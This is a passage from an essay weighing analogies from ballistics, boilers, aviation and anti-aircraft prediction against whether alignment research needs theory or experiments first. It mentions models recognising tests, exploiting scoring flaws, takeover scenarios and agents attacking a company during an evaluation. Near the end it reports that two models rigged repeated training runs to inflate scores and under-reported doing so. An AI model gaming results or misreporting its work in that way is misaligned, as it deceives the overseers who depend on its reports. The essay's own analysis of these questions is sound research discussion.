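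Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues compare AI development to industrial chemistry, in which engineers control the ingredients and conditions to get the product they want. AI developers, however, can predict a model's loss but not its exact properties. Marin registered a forecast of its large model's loss before training it. A developer could run a comparable test for alignment by publishing the expected rates of several kinds of misbehaviour before training its next flagship model, then letting an outside team measure the actual rates.

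## Does the comparison with ballistics hold?

The argument from ballistics to alignment has four steps:

1. Ballistics became predictive once it had reliable measurements, stable variables and validated models.
2. It needed all three, and would have stayed a craft without them.
3. Alignment research has them only in part.
4. So alignment will stay largely a craft until it has the rest.

The conclusion also assumes that alignment needs whatever ballistics needed. Part of this assumption is safe, because it follows from what a predictive theory is. Nobody can know that a theory gives correct numbers for untried cases without testing it on some of them, and the tests require measurements. A rule also can't carry over from old cases to new ones unless something in it stays the same. The assumption that the measurements and variables have to come before the theory is less safe, because it rests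 on the history of ballistics, and a single case could easily mislead us.

### One case, chosen afterwards

The pendulum, the chronograph and Bashforth's d²/w look like steps towards Gossot's tables because we know the tables worked. A fairer test would also include fields that met all three conditions and still couldn't predict very far.

Weather forecasters have good instruments and well-tested equations, and they check their forecasts every day, but they can't predict much about a particular day's weather more than about two weeks ahead because small errors grow too fast. If an error doubles every two days, an error of 1% reaches 100% in about 13 days. In ballistics, by contrast, a small error in muzzle velocity causes only a small error in range. A language model on a long task may be more like the weather, because it picks words partly at random and one different choice early on can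 change everything after it. Developers might then be able to predict how often a model misbehaves but not what it will do on a given occasion.

The three conditions were not enough even in ballistics. In 1914 the French army had access to a measured drag law and a sound method of calculation, but it still issued tables with impossible ranges. Good tables also required trained calculators, checking and money.

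The claim that ballistics needed all three conditions is stronger, but people needed some theory to meet them. Robins needed the laws of momentum to use his pendulum. The ballistic coefficient has no meaning apart from the equation of motion, since experimenters found it by choosing the value that made the calculated range match the measured one.

Theory could also have supplied a variable that the officers at Gâvre missed. They tabulated resistance against the shell's speed v, which left out the effect of temperature. Because resistance rises steeply near the speed of sound, a, it makes more physical sense to use the ratio of the two speeds:

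$$D = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\rho\,v^2 A\;C\!\left(\frac{v}{a}\right)$$

Here D is the force of the air on the shell, ρ is the air's density, A is the area the shell presents to the air, and C is a measured function. Nobody could have discovered the need for this ratio by firing at only one air temperature, however many shots they fired. Alignment researchers who put off theory until they have good measurements may therefore be putting off something that would help them build those measurements.

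### Boilers that burst

In his talk *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, Hoogland compares AI with the steam engine, which engineers improved by tinkering long before anyone understood heat. In 1817 a steamboat's boiler exploded at Norwich and killed ten people. A committee of the House of Commons recommended wrought-iron boilers in place of cast-iron ones, safety valves, and pressure tests before use. Hoogland likens these measures to more interpretable models, guardrails, and evaluations. He thinks that evaluations won't be enough in the long run and that AI will need its own equivalent of thermodynamics, the theory of heat and work.

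Thermodynamics certainly gave engineers a predictive theory of efficiency. By the 1850s physicists could state the largest share of its heat that any engine can turn into work:

$$\eta_{\max} = 1 - \frac{T_{\text{cold}}}{T_{\text{hot}}}$$

The temperatures are in kelvins, which start at absolute zero. Any steam engine with a condenser at 40°C, including one that nobody has built yet, can convert at most 26% of its heat into work with steam at 150°C and at most 40% with steam at 250°C.

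But the committee's safety measures didn't depend on any of this. The tension in the wall of a cylindrical boiler is

$$\sigma = \frac{p\,r}{t}$$

where p is the pressure, r the radius and t the thickness of the plate. Engineers could measure all three. A weighted valve keeps p below a chosen limit. If the opening is 5 centimetres across, for example, a 60-kilogram weight holds it shut until the pressure is about three atmospheres above that of the air outside. To test a boiler, engineers could fill it with cold water and pump it well above its working pressure. Water stores little energy when compressed, so a weak boiler would crack or leak instead of exploding.

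Engineers had reliable measurements, a stable variable and a harsh test for one narrow question, whether a boiler would hold. This is good evidence that safety doesn't always have to wait for a general theory. It also supports the claim that some version of the three conditions is necessary.

But the boilers went on exploding for much of the century, partly because crews who wanted more power weighed the valves down. Engineers could learn from each explosion because it killed only the people nearby. Nobody has yet found a quantity for language models that, like pressure, rises steadily towards a known limit before anything goes wrong.

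### What the Wright brothers did before they flew

The Wright brothers are a harder case, and writers on AI safety disagree about them. Some argue that the brothers succeeded by trial and error, since they could not have learned from any theory of the time how to control an aeroplane. Others argue that they ran remarkably few dangerous trials. Otto Lilienthal, the best-known glider pilot of the day, had died in a crash in 1896, and the brothers decided to solve control before they added an engine. They flew gliders as kites, kept low over soft sand, and tested small wings in a wind tunnel.

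The details favour the second view. The brothers calculated lift from a formula of the same kind as the early drag laws:

$$L = k\,S\,V^2\,C$$

S is the wing's area, V its speed, C a coefficient for its shape, and k a constant that engineers had used since the eighteenth century. In pounds, square feet and miles per hour, the usual value of k was 0.005. A wing of 300 square feet moving at 20 miles per hour, with C equal to 0.5, should lift 300 pounds. The gliders lifted much less than the brothers had calculated. From their own trials, the brothers put k at about 0.0033, which gives 198 pounds for the same wing. In 1901 they built the tunnel to measure C themselves, and they made their first powered flight two years later.

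They had no theory of why wings lift, but they had better measurements than their predecessors and a coefficient that more or less carried over from a wing a few inches long to one they could ride on. Air flows a little differently round small wings, and the tunnel tests favoured thinner, more strongly curved shapes than later designers found best. Still, they had a semi-empirical model with a known purpose, which is roughly what Gossot had.

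The AI equivalent of a wind tunnel would be small experiments whose results hold for large models. The rules for transferring a learning rate from a narrow network to a wide one come close, but they concern training rather than behaviour. The Wrights' caution also didn't prevent every accident. In 1908 Orville crashed during a demonstration, and his passenger, Thomas Selfridge, was killed. Some critics reject the comparison with AI altogether, because an AI system might behave safely in every test and then deliberately cause harm later, which was never a concern with aeroplanes.

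### Shells have no aims

The claim that alignment meets the three conditions only in part may be too optimistic, because it suggests that more work could meet them fully. A gunner wants to hit a place on a map, and anyone can measure how far the shell fell from it. Whether a model is aligned is partly a value judgement. Better instruments wouldn't remove that judgement, because two people can agree about everything a model did, such as writing a false statement about the moon landing on a developer's instructions, and still disagree about whether it behaved well.

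Ballistics did separate prediction from judgement, however. A range table showed where a shell would land, and officers decided whether to fire. Researchers can try to do the same by predicting how often a model will behave in a specified way and letting others decide how much of that behaviour is acceptable. This works well for revealing a password but less well for manipulating a user, because graders have to decide which responses are manipulative, which is a value judgement, before they can count them.

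A list of named behaviours also omits any that nobody anticipated. Such omissions hardly matter in a firing table, because a shell can't seek them out, but a model trained to pursue a goal may find ways to reach it that aren't on the list, as models that exploit flaws in their scoring already do.

### When the target reacts

When gunners fired at aircraft, their target had a pilot with aims of his own. In September 1940, while German bombers were attacking Britain, the mathematician Norbert Wiener offered his services to Vannevar Bush, who ran American war research. Wiener spent the next few years on a device to predict where an aircraft would be a few moments later. In *The Ontology of the Enemy*, an interview about this work, Najafi and Galison (2003) note that the project's success depended partly on the type of enemy Wiener imagined at the controls.

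By then calculating the shell's flight was the easier half of the problem. Suppose a shell takes 10 seconds to reach a bomber flying at 100 metres per second. The gunner aims 1,000 metres ahead. If the pilot begins a gentle turn as the gun fires, with a sideways acceleration of 2 metres per second every second, the bomber will be off its straight course by:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\times 2\times 10^2 = 100 \text{ metres}$$

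The shell can follow the range table exactly and still miss.

Wiener treated the pilot and the aircraft together as a kind of machine with regular habits. His method used records of past flight to find the forecast with the smallest average squared error. In the simplest version, x is the aircraft's present distance from a straight course, and ρ is the correlation between that distance now and when the shell arrives. The best forecast is ρx, and the typical error that remains is

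$$\sigma\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$$

where σ is the typical size of x. If ρ is 0.9, the method removes 56% of the error. If ρ is 0.5, it removes only 13%. A longer flight gives the pilot more time to do something new, so ρ falls as the target gets further away.

The correlation describes pilots who don't know about the predictor. Once they learn how the guns are aimed, they have a reason to change their habits, and that reason gets stronger as the predictor improves. Coste's coefficient failed because he had left something out of his law, but this kind of variable can fail because people use it. Gunners never used Wiener's device in the war. In 1944 they did very well against the V-1, a pilotless flying bomb that could not dodge. Its nearly constant course helped, but so did the better radar and the fuses that went off near the target, both of which the gunners had just received.

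A language model is in some ways easier to test than a pilot, because its weights stay fixed during a test and researchers can rerun it from the same point as often as they like. But the model may recognise from the text that it is being tested. Developers also train later models after seeing how earlier ones scored, so a test can stop being informative even if no model tries to defeat it.

Gunners could make one kind of prediction that didn't depend on the pilot's habits. An aircraft that could accelerate sideways at no more than 2 metres per second every second had to be within 25 metres of its straight course after 5 seconds, and within 100 metres after 10. AI developers can likewise limit what a model is able to do, for instance by cutting off its internet access, and worry less about what it would choose to do. Those limits need testing too, because OpenAI's agents managed to attack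 another company during an evaluation in July 2026.

### The case for experiments first

Even if alignment is still mostly craft, that doesn't mean researchers should look for theory first or that safety has to wait for it. Many researchers expect progress to come mainly from experiments, partly because errors build up quickly in long chains of reasoning. If every step has a 90% chance of being right, a chain of ten steps is right about 35% of the time, and a chain of twenty only about 12%. Experiments along the way catch mistakes before anyone builds on them. Without experiments, clever people can argue in rival schools for generations, as they did in much of medicine before the twentieth century.

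In this view, people usually learn to do something before they have a theory that explains it. James Watt greatly improved the steam engine in the 1760s, but Sadi Carnot didn't publish the first real theory of its limits until 1824. Alignment researchers should therefore deliberately produce the failures they fear in models too weak to do much harm, and learn to measure them. Researchers studying emergent misalignment and reward hacking are already doing this.

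Ballistics mostly supports this argument, since gunners learned how strong air resistance was from Robins's pendulum, not from mathematics. The argument is weakest where small models are a poor guide to large ones. Emergent misalignment, for example, was more severe in larger models, and a fix that works on a weak model may fail on a strong one. A sixty-year gap between building a machine and having a theory of it would also be much too long if the first very capable systems were dangerous. Supporters of experiments generally accept both points.

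### The case for theory first

The opposing argument is that developers can't run the most important test in advance. If a company tests a new treasurer by letting him run a small account that the directors check every week, his honesty there is little evidence of what he would do with the whole fund and no checks. Likewise, an AI system with the chance to take control from its developers would be in a situation unlike any of its tests, because in all of them people could still stop it. If it then behaved badly, people might be unable to correct the mistake. Developers would need a theory that could predict its behaviour in that situation from evidence gathered outside it, and the theory would have to be right the first time.

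Good theories can fail in new conditions. Newton's mechanics passed two centuries of tests, but the clock on a navigation satellite designed with it alone would gain about 38 microseconds a day on clocks on the ground. Light travels 11 kilometres in that time. Siacci's method also had a good record until gunners in 1914 fired at angles above its limit. They could at least see that their shells were missing and ask Haag for help.

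The second part of the argument is that, without an accepted theory, outsiders such as regulators have no common standard for deciding which companies, if any, have made their systems safe. One company can point to how rarely its model says anything offensive, another to tests that found no problems, and a third to its plan for having AI systems watch each other.

The first part of the argument counts against theory as much as against experiment, because a new theory of how models behave would also be untested in the situation that matters most. Some people who make the argument accept this and conclude that companies should stop developing such systems.

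Developers may also be able to avoid a single decisive trial. They could extend a system's powers in small steps, reversing any that went badly, to learn where their predictions begin to fail. But this helps only if a system with bad aims would reveal them early, because one that behaved well until no one could stop it would pass every step. The two sides probably differ mainly on whether models would do this, which no one can settle from the history of artillery.

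The problem of outsiders looks easier to solve. A regulator who doesn't understand a model can still require its developer to register forecasts of misbehaviour in advance. If those forecasts were repeatedly wrong, the developer would have trouble claiming that it understood its system. This wouldn't cover the situation that nobody can test, but it would help distinguish some real knowledge from confidence.

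### Cannonballs in orbit

*The Rocket Alignment Problem*, a fictional dialogue published by MIRI (the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), defends a different kind of theory and happens to use cannonballs. It imagines a world that builds aircraft but has no celestial mechanics. Beth, a researcher, worries that a rocket pointed at the Moon won't get there. She can't calculate any path to the Moon, so she works on an easier problem: how fast would a cannon have to fire a ball for it to circle a perfectly round Earth with no air? In our world the answer is simple. The ball falls towards the Earth at just the rate at which the surface curves away, which requires a speed of:

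$$v = \sqrt{gR} = \sqrt{9.81 \times 6{,}371{,}000} \approx 7{,}900 \text{ metres per second}$$

That is more than six times the highest muzzle velocity in the Gâvre trials. Her visitor Alfonso objects that nobody intends to fire rockets out of cannons. Beth knows this, but argues that anyone who could land a rocket on the Moon would find the cannonball problem easy, so people who can't solve it are far from ready to attempt a landing. She also expects pilots to steer, but they need the theory to put the rocket on a course that steering can correct.

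Beth also defends simple problems because people can prove each other wrong about them. If someone proposes a complicated rocket and she explains why it would miss, they can always reply that their rocket won't do that. Charbonnier made officers write down their numbers before firing for a similar reason.

Ballistics shows how idealised theories can succeed or fail. Galileo's parabola ignored air resistance and gave a range 34 times too long for Robins's musket. Newton's orbits also ignore air resistance, but they are extremely accurate because there is almost no air at that height. To tell which kind of idealisation they have, researchers need to know how large the omitted effect is, and Robins could learn that only by measuring it. Nobody has made a comparable measurement for idealised theories of AI agents.

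*An extended rocket alignment analogy* agrees that nobody could have reached the Moon without Newton's mechanics, but argues that rocketry had other problems at least as hard. Chemists had to find fuels that were powerful but didn't explode too easily, and one early candidate tended to blow off people's fingers. The outside of the space shuttle had to survive temperatures from about −155°C to 1,650°C, which required new materials. Engineers solved these problems with a mixture of theory and dangerous trials. In 1800 nobody could have listed all the sciences that a Moon landing would require, so it would have been a mistake to abandon any of them because its researchers weren't working directly on reaching the Moon.

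This is a sensible argument for supporting several kinds of alignment research at once. A reader of the post complained, with some justification, that it never explains what the fuel and the heat shield correspond to in AI. The original dialogue has a similar limitation. It explains very clearly what lacking a basic theory would be like, but offers no evidence that alignment lacks one.

### How long it might take

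About 145 years passed between Robins's book and Gossot's tables. Few people expect alignment researchers to have that long, but the elapsed time is a poor measure of the work involved. The French navy began its trials without a pendulum, although Robins had described one ninety years earlier. Bashforth's chronograph needed electromagnets, which did not exist before the 1820s. He began building it in 1864 and published a general table for pointed shells only seven years later. A good instrument saved far more time than faster calculation would have.

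AI is now speeding up AI research. Staff at the evaluator METR spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its employees for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the underlying figures. On Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks, progress was 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4.

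METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026) take this to mean that AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast (roughly 2^0.8). They now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. Cotra (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026) points out that if the acceleration compounds, simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

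Outsiders can't fully check the estimate, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR also says that much of this evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways. But the estimated speedup was larger than the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected. He had predicted that AI would speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

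Faster research helps alignment only if alignment speeds up relative to everything else. Suppose that at the old pace a usable theory of alignment would take A years and dangerous systems would take C years, and that AI speeds up the two kinds of work by factors s_A and s_C. The theory comes first only if:

$$\frac{A}{s_A} < \frac{C}{s_C}$$

If the theory is 20 years away (A) and dangerous systems are 10 years away (C), doubling the speed of work on both means the theory arrives after 10 years and the dangerous systems after 5, so the theory is still late. It arrives in time only if alignment research speeds up more than twice as much as the work leading to dangerous systems.

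There are reasons to expect the opposite. METR's estimate is for well-specified tasks, where a program can often check the answer, and alignment has fewer of these. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that it's unclear how far the finding applies to more complex work. Understanding a model better can also help people make it more capable. Perhaps the most useful theory in deep learning explains how to carry learning rates from small networks to large ones, and it mostly makes large models cheaper to train well. Measurement may even be getting worse, since Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure.

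Somebody has to think of a new instrument like Bashforth's, so it matters whether AI can invent methods as well as carry them out. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which Epoch AI asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a training technique, giving each model 3,000 hours of computing on graphics chips. Epoch AI compared the results with a recent human invention that neither model had seen, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, and 15% after adjusting for how much it slowed training. Sol seems to have copied earlier techniques. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

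Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs to make their results look better, and their reasoning took into account that this would inflate the scores. This works because results vary by chance. If a useless method's scores have a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will beat the average by about 1.5 points. Fable 5 mentioned the extra runs only in passing, and Sol didn't mention them at all.

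This doesn't contradict METR's result, because METR studied people working with AI, while Epoch tested models working alone. Epoch's test covered only one invention, and newer models have already replaced the two it tested. GPT-6 Astra, whose training data probably included the human method, scored higher but still didn't match that method. Owen and Bye say progress has been exceptionally fast and plan to repeat the test.

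The misleading reports may matter more for alignment than the low scores. A team that used such a model to develop a measure of honesty would have to check the model's experiments, and checking doesn't get faster just because the experiments do. If checking takes 30% of a project and AI does everything else ten times as fast, the project goes only 2.7 times as fast. Even if AI did the rest instantly, the project would go only 3.3 times as fast. To go beyond that, people would have to check AI's work more quickly without missing its mistakes. That is easier in research on training, where a team can measure the loss again, than in research on honesty, where graders may not agree on what they are looking for.
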